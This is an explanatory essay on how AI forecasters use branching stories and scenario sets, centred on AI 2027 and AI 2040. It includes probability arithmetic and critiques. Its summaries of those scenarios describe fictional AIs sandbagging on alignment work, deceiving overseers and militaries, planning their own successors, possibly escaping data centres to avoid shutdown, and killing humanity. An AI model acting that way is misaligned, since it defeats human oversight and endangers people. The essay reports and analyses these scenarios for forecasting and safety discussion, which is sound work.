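# Branching Endings and Sets of Scenarios in AI Forecasting

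## What a single story can say about an uncertain future

People who forecast advanced artificial intelligence often write their forecasts as stories. In this field, a scenario is a concrete, step-by-step account of how events could unfold, with or without a claim about how likely it is. AI 2027, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a widely read example with two endings. Governments write scenarios too, usually several at a time.

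A single story follows only one of the many courses that events could take. Writers have tried three ways to show more of them. Some give one story several endings. Others publish a scenario set, which is two or more separate stories meant to be read together. Others run a game or computer model many times and collect the resulting paths in an ensemble, so that they can count how often different paths occur. Each method conveys only part of the spread, meaning the range of possible outcomes and how probability is distributed over them. How much a method leaves out depends on how much a single story can convey.

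### Scenarios, forecasts and recommendations

A forecast in the strict sense is the probability of an event that someone can later check, such as a 40% chance that AI will do all of a software company's programming by the end of 2029. A recommendation is a statement of what people ought to do. Writers can present either as a story, and the results look much the same.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told readers of *AI 2027* that their goal was predictive accuracy and that the story was not a recommendation. Fifteen months later the same organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, another long story with dated events, in which the American and Chinese governments put off superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) until 2040. The organisation announced it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The five stories in the British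 Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) are neither predictions nor recommendations. Their writers left likelihoods out of scope, and they assumed no UK government intervention so that officials could test policies against each story.

Someone who mistakes a recommendation for a forecast will think a treaty is more likely than its advocates do. Similarly, a reader who treats five unweighted stories as a forecast may assign each one a 20% probability, even though nobody proposed those odds.

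### Why write a story at all

A list can state probabilities more briefly than a story can. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that the two complement each other. He said that writing a possibility out in full can make it look more plausible than expected, or expose plot holes that rewriting can't fix.

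AI Futures Project found one of those gaps in its own work. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, its blog post of October 2025, describes how the team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause at a certain point in a story. A robust agreement would need technology for checking that the other side complied, and much of that technology did not exist. This gap is easy to miss in a bullet point such as "negotiate a pause", and it appeared only when somebody had to write the month before the pause. The writers added a crash programme to build the technology earlier in the story, and they changed their real policy priorities to match.

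Writing a story can also lead forecasters to questions they had not thought to ask. Kokotajlo (2021) wrote *What 2026 looks like* one year at a time, starting with a history of 2022 and taking each finished year as given when writing the next. He told Collier that it occurred to him to ask what chatbots would come to believe about themselves only when he reached a certain year of the story.

The other common argument for concreteness is that people can check it afterwards. The AI Futures Project does this with its own work: write a detailed path, wait, see whether events are roughly following it, and if so estimate how fast they are moving along it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the story's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) had the figure at roughly 70–90%, and also listed misses, among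 them a consolidation of China's AI projects that had not happened. This is a real test, and vaguer writing would escape it. But it tests one path. It cannot show whether the writers were right about how uncertain to be, because a story, unlike a list of probabilities, carries no record of how sure they were at each point. As AI Futures Project conceded, it is awkward to write that "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" and then go on with the plot. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.)

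### Why every detailed story is improbable

A story is a chain of events. The chance that the whole chain comes true is the chance of the first event, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on to the end:

P(story) = P(e₁) × P(e₂ | e₁) × P(e₃ | e₁, e₂) × … × P(eₙ | e₁, …, eₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a writer is 80% sure of each of ten steps, assuming the earlier ones happened. The whole story then has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty such steps, the probability falls to about 1%.

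The probability of a long scenario depends on how likely each event is given the earlier ones, which critics of such scenarios sometimes overlook. Suppose ten events each have a 50% chance when considered alone. If they were independent, the chance of all ten would be about one in a thousand. But if the first makes the second 95% likely, the first two together make the third 95% likely, and so on, the chance of all ten is about 32%. A story becomes less probable with each point at which things could still go another way, and a long chain of consequences may contain few such points.

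Real scenarios contain many specific details. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, and that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen. The story depends on misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended. The team made themselves specify those goals, and Lifland recalled giving their choice perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

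An improbable story can have a probable outcome, because many different stories can end the same way and the probability of the outcome is the sum over all of them. Showing that an AI would not acquire the particular goals in AI 2027 rules out that story but not the others with the same ending. Likewise, evidence for the broad outcome is not evidence for the particular version. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* recommends taking a story apart and asking of every piece, "How do we know this detail?" This helps because people tend to judge a story more likely when it has extra detail, though the detail makes it less likely, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

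A low probability is not in itself an objection to a story, because any equally detailed alternative will also have a low probability. Kokotajlo claimed only that he knew of no similarly detailed path that was clearly more plausible than the 2021 story, and a story with a 1% probability can meet that standard.

### Why the likeliest step can be the wrong one

Lifland explained on AXRP why a single story goes wrong if the writer picks the most likely event at every step, even though that seems the natural choice. If there is a 3% chance each month that something extreme happens, then in any given month it most likely won't. The writer therefore leaves it out every month and ends up with a future in which nothing extreme ever happens.

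Over 36 months, the chance of that quiet future is 0.97³⁶, or about 33%. The chance of exactly one extreme event is about 37%, and of two or more about 29%. The step-by-step method therefore produces a story that is wrong about something important two times out of three, even though the writer made no mistake at any single step. The quiet path is more likely than any other particular path. A story whose only extreme event comes in the fourteenth month, for example, has a probability of about 1%. But there are 36 such stories, one for each month, and together they are more likely than the quiet one.

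Within weeks of AI 2027's publication, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the scenario "unrealistically smooth" in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He listed the kinds of events that interrupt real history, such as wars, terrorist attacks, sudden tariffs and the disgrace of an important chief executive. He also recognized that adding a few strange events would make the story more like the real future in general but less likely in its particulars. Lifland came to think the team should probably have added more of them anyway, though he expected critics to seize on whichever ones it picked.

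The choice of the most likely story also depends on how finely the writer divides the options. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to an AI having the goals its developers intended and 60% to its having other goals, spread evenly over six kinds at 10% each. If the forecaster picks the most likely of all seven possibilities, the story will be about a well-behaved AI. But the story will be about a misaligned AI if the forecaster first chooses between intended and unintended goals, and only then among the six kinds. Lifland said that for the large questions the team tried to depict what it thought most likely and then filled in details it knew to be unlikely, which amounts to the second method. This policy is sensible, but the story it produces depends partly on where the writer drew the categories.

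### Mode, median and coverage

A version of this problem arises with dates, where numbers make it easier to see. Here is an invented forecast of the year an AI milestone arrives.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 13% | 48% |
| 2030 | 12% | 60% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | 100% |

The mode is the most likely year, here 2027. The median is the year in which the running total of probability passes 50%, here 2030. A forecaster with these beliefs can set a story in 2027 because no other year is as likely, and still think there is an 80% chance that the milestone comes later or not at all.

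The two numbers differ in this way whenever delays can be longer than accelerations. Harms pointed out that a lucky breakthrough can save only a limited amount of time, while strict regulation or a collapse of civilisation can cause a much longer delay. The gap also existed for Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031 when AI 2027 was published.

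Coverage is the share of total probability that falls on futures resembling at least one scenario in a set. If a future resembles a story only when the milestone arrives in the same year, a set with one story in 2027 and one in 2030 covers 20% plus 12%, or 32%. If the milestone can arrive up to a year earlier or later, the same two stories cover 64%. Coverage therefore depends on a judgement about how closely a future must match a story. A looser standard raises coverage, but readers can then conclude less from learning that the future will resemble one of the stories.

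### What a second ending adds

A branching scenario has a trunk, which is the part all its endings share, and a branch point, which is the event where it splits. None of the endings can happen unless the trunk does, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than the trunk's.

Suppose a story's shared trunk has a probability of 10% and the story then splits 70/30. The two endings have probabilities of 7% and 3%, and the remaining 90% lies outside both. Adding a third or fourth ending would divide the 10% further without increasing it; only a shorter trunk can increase it. If each step has a probability of 80%, the trunk has a probability of 51% when the story forks after the third step and 11% when it forks after the tenth.

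The 70/30 split is also easy to misread, because it applies only if the trunk comes true. If the 70% ending is a disaster, and disaster has a 40% chance in the other 90% of futures, the overall chance of disaster is 7% plus 36%, or 43%. A reader who took 70% as the overall chance would be off by 27 percentage points, even though the writer had stated nothing false.

Unlike a single story, a forked one shows readers which decision the writers think matters and what follows from each choice, because everything before the branch point is the same in both versions. Lifland told AXRP that the AI 2027 team found it useful to ask what success would look like, and worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. The second ending addresses that worry for the decision at the fork, but not for anything before it, including how fast the technology advances.

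The combined probability of stories that branch from a shared opening can't exceed the probability of that opening, but stories that differ from the start have no such limit. Five mutually exclusive stories at 4% each cover 20%, and a sixth could add to that. The Government Office for Science's five stories follow this approach, with AI progress slowing in two, continuing in two and accelerating sharply in one. Their probabilities can't be added, however, because the Office assigns no likelihoods and the stories are not mutually exclusive. It expects the real future to mix elements of several. Stories that differ from the start are also harder to compare. When two stories differ in the pace of progress, the spread of the technology and relations between states all at once, a reader cannot tell which difference made one of them turn out better.

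### Four things a set might convey

It helps to ask which of four things a group of scenarios is meant to convey. One is the range of possible futures, meaning how different they are from one another. Stories with different beginnings convey this well, unlike a single story that branches only near its end.

Another is the weights, meaning how probability is divided among those futures. Prose conveys these poorly. In the invented forecast above, the 2027 story deserves nearly twice the weight of the 2030 story, but two chapters of equal length look equally likely, and the 68% probability that matches neither year doesn't appear at all. Showing the weights requires either stated probabilities or an ensemble large enough that readers can count how many stories reach each outcome.

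A set of scenarios might instead be meant to show which events or decisions separate one future from another. This is what branching endings do best, provided that the branch point really causes the difference and the writers have not changed other things later in one branch without saying so.

Comparing stories can also show which actions work in several futures. AI Futures Project warned that a writer's best guess "might still not be that likely", and concluded that policies should also work in many other plausible worlds. The Government Office for Science intends its five stories mainly for this purpose. Officials can do some of this without probabilities, by dropping a plan that fails in every story or fixing one that fails in most. Beyond that, they need to know how likely each story is. Suppose a policy succeeds in four stories that cover 5% of the probability each and fails in a fifth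 that covers 30%. It succeeds in most of the stories but is more likely to fail than succeed across the futures they cover, and nobody has checked how it does in the other 50%.

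## AI 2027: one shared story with two endings

AI 2027 tells one story from mid-2025 to October 2027, then splits into two endings. In one, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, people keep control of AI and become rich. The writers reached the bad ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and the good one by asking how things could have gone well instead. So readers can learn less from comparing the two endings than the matching layout suggests.

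### How the team wrote it

Eli Lifland wrote the first draft of AI 2027 in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, according to Lifland's August 2026 interview with AXRP. Thomas Larsen joined around mid-2024, and the three worked on the scenario for about nine more months. Romeo Dean, working part-time, forecast computing power and security. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

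Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again from the present, and they repeated this many times. They weren't trying to reach any particular outcome, and this process produced the race ending.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending afterwards. They explain in an appendix that they returned to the branch point and asked what would most likely keep humans in control. They left in place the problems from the shared story, including a misaligned AI and a small group of people with great power over it. This ending also went through several versions.

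Asking what happens next is different from asking how a chosen result could come about. Someone leaving for the airport could ask when they will probably arrive, or how they would most likely get there on time. The second answer would include light traffic, even on a day when heavy traffic is more likely. Similarly, some of the good luck in the slowdown ending is there because the writers asked the second kind of question.

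Some parts of the story were also much harder to revise than others. Lifland said the team could adjust the figures for computing power without changing much else. Moving the main events to 2028 or 2029, or making takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have taken far more work. (Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding humans at every cognitive task.) The team did its forecasts of timing and takeoff fairly late, and used them mainly to explain its reasoning and space out the milestones. The story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the project began. By publication his median had moved later, but the dates had stayed roughly the same.

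### The trunk and the vote

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for whichever real one is ahead. OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. China steals a copy of Agent-2 in February 2027. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which can do the work of the best human programmers, is faster than they are, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, and they make a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week.

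Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and the small part meant to teach honesty could not distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest, except in a few areas that were easy to check. Agent-4 now plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

OpenBrain's researchers find two signs of this. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks (work on giving an AI the goals its developers intend), which suggests that Agent-4 had been underperforming on purpose. Tools that monitor Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. Neither is proof, because both could have innocent explanations.

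In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks a memo about these findings to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese project, is only two months behind. The story splits into its two endings when the committee votes.

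The committee votes 6 to 4 in both endings, but for opposite sides. If the same ten people vote in each, two of them switch. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the committee votes to slow down because of public pressure and its members' own fears of misalignment, but those pressures also exist just before the vote to continue. The two endings therefore start from the same facts, and nothing in the shared story explains why the two members would vote one way or the other. A close vote also does not mean the outcome was hard to predict, since a committee can split 6 to 4 even when everyone knew in advance which side would win.

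### The race ending

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. In November, China's leader, frightened by his own researchers' warnings, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. The American president refuses because the United States is winning. By December 2027, AI is superintelligent and powerful officials talk to Agent-5 for hours every day.

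The AIs don't attack for another two and a half years. During 2028 Agent-5 manages the economy so skilfully that people who lose their jobs are happy to be replaced. The American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm themselves. They make peace in 2029 by agreeing to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both nations flourish. But the two AIs that design it are misaligned, and they make it serve them instead. By 2030 its factories have spread so far that people are in the way, and in mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

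### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, so they must write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier research. The copies contradict one another because they can no longer agree on a false account, and this persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

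OpenBrain then trains Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up AI research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is misaligned too, but the researchers can see any plotting in its written reasoning, which they also use to work out which training methods instil the right goals. By January 2028 they have an aligned model, Safer-2. Meanwhile the president makes the five nearest American rivals close their projects and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50% and helps it regain the lead it lost by slowing down.

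The superintelligent Safer-4 arrives in April 2028. China has not slowed down, and its AI, DeepCent-2, is misaligned. In July the two AIs negotiate a treaty in which DeepCent-2 secretly betrays China in exchange for a share of the resources in space, and Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House. Over the next two years poverty disappears and medicine advances quickly. The AIs organise a bloodless coup that leads to elections in China around 2030, countries join a world government under American control, and people start to settle the solar system.

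| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk (to October 2027) | Same | Same |
| Vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Time from one to the other | 9 months | 13 months |
| Leading American AI | Misaligned | Aligned from January 2028 |
| Leading Chinese AI | Misaligned | Misaligned |
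| US–China deal | AIs negotiate it in 2029 | AIs negotiate it in July 2028 |
| Who holds power in 2030 | Misaligned AI | A small committee, or those it has handed power to |
| Humanity | Almost everyone dies | Survives and prospers |

The endings have much in common despite their different outcomes. The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months. In both endings, the two countries race to build robots and weapons, then let AIs negotiate a treaty that ends the race and replaces the existing AIs with a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1. The treaty leads to extinction in the race ending but to peace in the slowdown ending, because there one of the two AIs negotiating it is working for people.

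### Why they wrote a second ending

The race ending seemed most plausible to the authors. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Lifland why they had written a second ending. Lifland said that they feared looking overconfident, and that working out what success would look like showed which decisions separated the two outcomes. Two endings also seemed likely to appeal to a wider range of readers.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also wanted to get a response from people more optimistic than themselves. They thought many people, notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, were aiming for something like the slowdown ending. They invited those companies to describe their goal in a scenario of about ten pages, starting from the present or from some point in AI 2027.

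The second ending makes the forecast look less certain, but readers can't tell how uncertain the authors were, because the scenario presents the two endings as equal alternatives and gives no probabilities for them. Even a reader who learns that the race ending is likelier can't tell whether the authors meant 55% or 95%.

Lifland also described an ending the team failed to write. In the published slowdown, OpenBrain solves alignment after giving up only a few months. The team tried to write a more robust version, in which things would still go well if a pause of two or three months were too short. They struggled to make it seem realistic, because a longer pause required political assumptions they found very hard to make. Lifland thought this difficulty was valuable to know about.

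This failure is some evidence that a good outcome is hard to reach, but only from the situation the shared story creates. By October 2027 China has stolen an important model and is two months behind, the two governments distrust each other, and Agent-4 already runs much of OpenBrain's daily work. These conditions make it hard to write a plausible long pause. The failure is weaker evidence about what governments could arrange if they started a year or two earlier.

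### A forecast of success, not a plan for it

Readers can easily mistake the better of two endings for advice, so Kokotajlo and colleagues say at the branch point, and again at the end of the slowdown ending, that this ending is not a recommendation. They think the committee was right to slow down, but they do not endorse many of the choices that follow, and they write that the ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions".

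They might have had several choices in mind. A few months after the slowdown, the president rejects a compromise with China and decides to try to defeat it. Some alignment researchers beg for more time before OpenBrain goes further with Safer-4, and OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the most powerful technology in the world, and the public knows few details about it.

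The authors also left open what this committee does with its power. They wrote in an appendix that its members might hand control to Congress and eventually to the public, or might use the AIs to end democracy and keep power indefinitely, and they considered both plausible. In effect, the slowdown ending branches again, though the main story doesn't explore this. Humans remain in control either way, but the difference would be enormous for most people.

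### Harms's objection

Max Harms agreed with much of AI 2027, but in a 2025 essay for MIRI he called the race ending the only realistic one and wrote that the slowdown ending contained "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He did not object to hopeful stories, and had written one himself, but thought writers should label them clearly.

Some of Harms's doubts concern Agent-4. He argued that an AI trained on text from the internet would probably have read AI 2027, so it would know that a committee might shut it down. He expected it to prepare by escaping from the company's data centres. Kokotajlo and colleagues had considered this in a footnote. They thought that an AI in Agent-4's position would probably stay, because people would eventually notice an escape and the AI was already on course to design its successor. They added that they could be wrong and gave several reasons why an AI might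 try to escape. If Harms is right, shutting Agent-4 down in the company's data centres would not be enough, and the slowdown might fail within weeks.

Harms also doubted that political leaders would respond as the story requires. Leaders are used to managing people, so he expected them to ask for better oversight of the AI when they needed a fundamentally different kind of AI. He did not hold this view firmly, since executives with an engineering background might influence the leaders. He was more confident that people would coordinate badly. A country that went back to weaker models would fall behind, and if both countries paused, people who wanted to go faster would take the models elsewhere. He thought only a global moratorium was likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve. He also found it implausible that an American election would go smoothly while the government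 was so deeply involved with AI.

Harms also criticized how OpenBrain gets from Safer-1 to Safer-2. The researchers train many models, read their thoughts to find what is wrong, and change the training until one has the right goals. Harms approved of several precautions in the story, such as keeping the reasoning in English and not training it to look good. But he warned that people who select hard for AIs that seem safe may end up with AIs that are good at seeming safe. This is a more serious problem for the ending than an implausible election, because everything after January 2028 depends on Safer-2 being aligned.

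He also disagrees with some of the events before the story branches. He expected several American companies to be close together, with no clear leader, and thought that China might be level or ahead by August 2027. In the story, OpenBrain can slow down because it has a two-month lead, and the committee would face a much harder choice without one.

The authors concede much of this. Filan suggested to Lifland that, apart from the decision to slow down, humanity gets luckier than it should at several points in the slowdown ending, and Lifland agreed. Lifland added that all the authors would agree that OpenBrain could not be very confident of success, because AI was improving uncomfortably fast even with the extra months. Kokotajlo and colleagues had already listed luck among the things the ending relied on. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how unlikely the ending is. Harms guessed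 that he found it even less realistic than they did.

A story about success can include lucky events and still be useful, as long as readers don't assume the luck will happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slowing down raises the chance of humans staying in control from 5% to 25%. That would be an excellent reason to slow down, but humans would still lose control in three out of four futures where the committee slowed down. In the two endings, racing leads to extinction and slowing down leads to prosperity, so slowing down seems to raise the chance from 0% to 100%.

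### The uncertainty in the notes

Much of the authors' uncertainty appears only in their notes and appendices. The largest example is the speed of takeoff. Over the course of 2027, the story's AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at every task. That pace was roughly the authors' median guess, but they thought takeoff could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster, taking as little as ten weeks or as long as five years. Counting from the start of 2027, superintelligence could arrive anytime between March 2027 and the end of 2031, whereas the two endings have it arriving four months apart.

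The authors were also unsure when takeoff would start. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI were three years apart, and in November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario's front page explaining that 2027 had been only their most likely year. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that if superhuman coders arrived after March 2027, they would also expect the rest of takeoff to take longer, because the delay would suggest that the remaining steps were harder too. A slower takeoff would give governments more time to act before superintelligence, and neither ending shows how they might use that time.

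AI 2027 bases Agent-4's goals on one hypothesis, in which an AI learns to seek things that are useful for almost any task, such as knowledge and influence, and comes to pursue them for their own sake. Lifland recalled putting this guess at 10–20%. In the story, Agent-4 doesn't care at all what people want, but the authors wrote that such an AI could also quite plausibly care about people to some extent. An AI like that might still take over, but it might not kill everyone.

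The trunk could have forked months before the committee's vote, towards either a better or a worse future. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought it very plausible that nobody would catch an AI like Agent-4, in which case there would be no memo to leak and the committee might have nothing to vote on. They were also unsure whether AIs would still reason in readable English by the time they automated AI research. In the trunk, AIs stop doing so in March 2027. If they continued, people could notice misalignment much more easily, and Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic".

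The fork also comes after the part of the story that the writers trusted most. They based events through 2026 largely on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, but from 2027 on they had to guess how much AI would speed up its own development. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes April 2027 as the last point in the scenario that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction, because after that major governments will consider extreme moves. The organisation's tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about an AI crisis, start at that point. The vote takes place six months later, when the most important actor is an AI better than any human at AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues compared predicting its strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

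Neither ending covers a future in which advanced AI takes decades, because both branch from a story that has already reached Agent-4 by September 2027. Harms wrote that nobody associated with AI 2027 was more than 95% sure that AI would transform the world within twenty years, and he guessed that most of the authors were well below 90%. He considered a longer wait one of the better hopes for humanity.

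The authors explored other branches while writing. AI Futures Project credits David Abecassis on the same page for early ideas and feedback and for writing an alternate branch. The organisation also offered $2,500 to anyone who wrote a high-quality alternative scenario, and named three existing stories by other people that would have met its standard. Contributions like these can cover futures outside the shared story.

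### What changes at the fork

The fork mainly shows uncertainty about one decision and about whether alignment then works. These are separate questions, but AI 2027 changes both answers together, so it has endings for two of the four possible combinations.

| | Alignment succeeds | Alignment fails |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenBrain continues** | No ending: the quick fixes to Agent-4 work | Race ending |
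| **OpenBrain slows down** | Slowdown ending | No ending: Safer-4 is misaligned and nobody finds out in time |

Both missing cases matter. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that most leading AI companies were arguably aiming for something close to the case at the top left. They gathered from conversations with people who worked there that most did not expect to have to slow down, because they thought their AIs would not be misaligned to begin with. The race ending assumes that the AIs are misaligned, so it does not show people who hold this view how their version of events would end.

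The case at the bottom right is even closer to the published story. In April 2028 OpenBrain's researchers disagree about whether Safer-4 is aligned. The tests look good, but AIs wrote most of them, and if the researchers made a mistake earlier, they will not discover it until it is too late. They cannot tell from anything they observe whether they are in the slowdown ending or in the missing case beside it. The DeepCent subplot gives some idea of how that case could begin. China's leaders choose an alignment method that everyone present thinks is likely to work, and it fails.

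The two endings differ in both the vote and whether alignment succeeds, so comparing them cannot show how much the vote matters by itself. To judge that, readers would need to know how likely alignment is to succeed if OpenBrain continues and how likely if it slows down, but AI 2027 gives neither probability.

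## AI 2040: five branches with stated odds

AI 2040 has five branches and gives probabilities for most of them, while AI 2027 has two endings and no estimate of how likely alignment is to succeed in either. Largely the same team published AI 2040 on 9 July 2026. Thomas Larsen led the project, with Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo as co-authors. They estimated how likely the United States is to take each branch and, separately, how likely each branch is to end well. The numbers are in a supplement, and the main text follows a branch they consider unlikely.

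### One trunk, five policies

The five branches share an opening that starts in 2027, when Congress passes a transparency law that does little to change the race between AI companies. By 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget, and AI is the main issue in the presidential election. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that the candidates debate five policies and that the story doesn't specify who wins. The winner carries out the policy they argued for, and the branches separate in 2029.

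AI 2040 orders its five policies by speed. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, summarises each one. The fastest policy is Plan D, the race, in which the government changes little. AI companies automate programming in early 2030 and reach superintelligence about a year later. At that point, AI 2040 refers readers to the race ending of AI 2027.

In Plan C, "burn the lead", the leading American company reluctantly pauses. Its rivals catch up, and the companies tell the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still stay ahead of China. They start automating AI research again, and from there the sketch continues with AI 2027's slowdown ending.

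In Plan B, "fight China", the United States merges the work of its main AI companies into one project under the president's control and tries to slow China down. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to AIs and moving closer to war.

Plan S, "shut it all down", is a global moratorium on more capable AI, though existing models keep running. The authors have some sympathy for it and think it might be better than their own proposal. They rank it lower because they expect a shutdown to collapse into another race within about a decade, with less alignment research done in the meantime.

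AI 2040 proposes Plan A, a verified slowdown. In 2029 the United States offers China a deal, and China accepts. The owners of large data centres declare their chips, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops while engineers set up better ways of checking compliance. Research resumes in 2030, but companies must publish nearly all of it, so dozens of them in many countries catch up with the leaders. In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field. Governments hold it at that level while researchers work on alignment, then allow a careful move towards superintelligence to begin in 2040.

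Plan A differs from the three plans without a deal in allowing inspection. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July, Kokotajlo said that the sketches of Plans B, C and D all include negotiations with China. The talks fail each time because the United States won't let China verify US compliance. Comparing the branches therefore shows readers that the authors consider US acceptance of inspection the most important concession.

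### Paths the fork leaves out

Kokotajlo soon regretted that almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. He told Lawfare that serious regulation at home should probably have come first. He thought China would take an American proposal more seriously if the United States had already made some sacrifices itself. He also worried that a deal in 2029 would come too late. His median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, which implies about an even chance of that.

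The supplement includes a domestic option, which Lifland calls C+. In it, the government uses regulation to slow AI companies by at least two months, without sabotaging China or making a deal. C+ has no story of its own among the five branches, and the flowchart has no route from C+ to Plan A, although Kokotajlo now recommends roughly that sequence. A single fork makes policies look mutually exclusive even when a government could adopt one after another.

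A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the government doesn't simply take over the AI companies if they are so powerful and so unpopular by 2028. Something close to a takeover happens in Plan B, but alongside sabotage of China. No branch shows a government taking over the companies and then making a deal or shutting them down.

### Why the default date moved to 2030

In AI 2027, companies automate AI research in 2027. In AI 2040, they would do so in 2030 if nobody slowed them down. According to Hamamoto, the dates differ mainly because each scenario used a different author's median from the time when work on it began: Kokotajlo's for AI 2027 and Larsen's for AI 2040.

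Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the AI Futures Project wants its scenarios to have different default years because the team is uncertain about timing. He himself considered 2030 rather late. The team had announced this aim in an October 2025 post on testing policies, where it wrote of producing many scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points "to adequately cover the tree of future possibilities".

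Two default years for AGI cover more possibilities than one, but both are early. When the team finished AI 2027, the authors other than Kokotajlo had median AGI forecasts ranging from 2031 to 2035, and neither scenario shows a world where AGI takes that long by default. The two stories also differ in their politics, so comparing them doesn't show what three extra years alone would change.

### The authors' odds

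Lifland compared the plans in a supplement called *Comparing Possible Plans*. Hamamoto reports these figures from it:

| Plan | Chance of happening | Time from automated programmer to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 3–15% | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| B: fight China | 8–15% | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% |
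| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| C: burn the lead | 10–20% | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | 25–50% | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |

The ranges in the second column come from five of the six authors. All five thought Plan D was the most likely path, with Larsen at 50%, Kokotajlo and Dean at 30%, Greenblatt at 28% and Lifland at 25%. The other columns are Lifland's medians. They average over good and bad ways of carrying out each plan and assume that a government starts attempting the plan in early 2029. Plan S has no row because the authors included it under "Other" when giving their odds.

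Lifland wrote that he was "very much not confident" in the precise figures, but was confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. Part of his reason is the amount of safety work each plan allows, which he estimated at about 200 researcher-years in Plan D and a million in Plan A.

The authors disagree much more about Plan D, the race, than about Plan A, their own proposal. On slightly looser assumptions, their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover range from 70% to 81% under Plan A, and from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) under Plan D. Moving from D to A would therefore raise the chance by at least 60 percentage points on Kokotajlo's estimates and by at most 26 on Greenblatt's. Both support Plan A, but Kokotajlo has far more reason to make large sacrifices for it.

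These numbers also help estimate how much the committee's vote matters, a question AI 2027 left open. Plan C continues into the slowdown ending and Plan D into the race ending. Lifland gives Plan C a 40% chance of avoiding a takeover and Plan D a 25% chance. The plans match the endings only loosely, since they start in a different year and cover many possible versions, but the comparison suggests that slowing down by a few months raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by about 15 percentage points, far less than the two endings imply.

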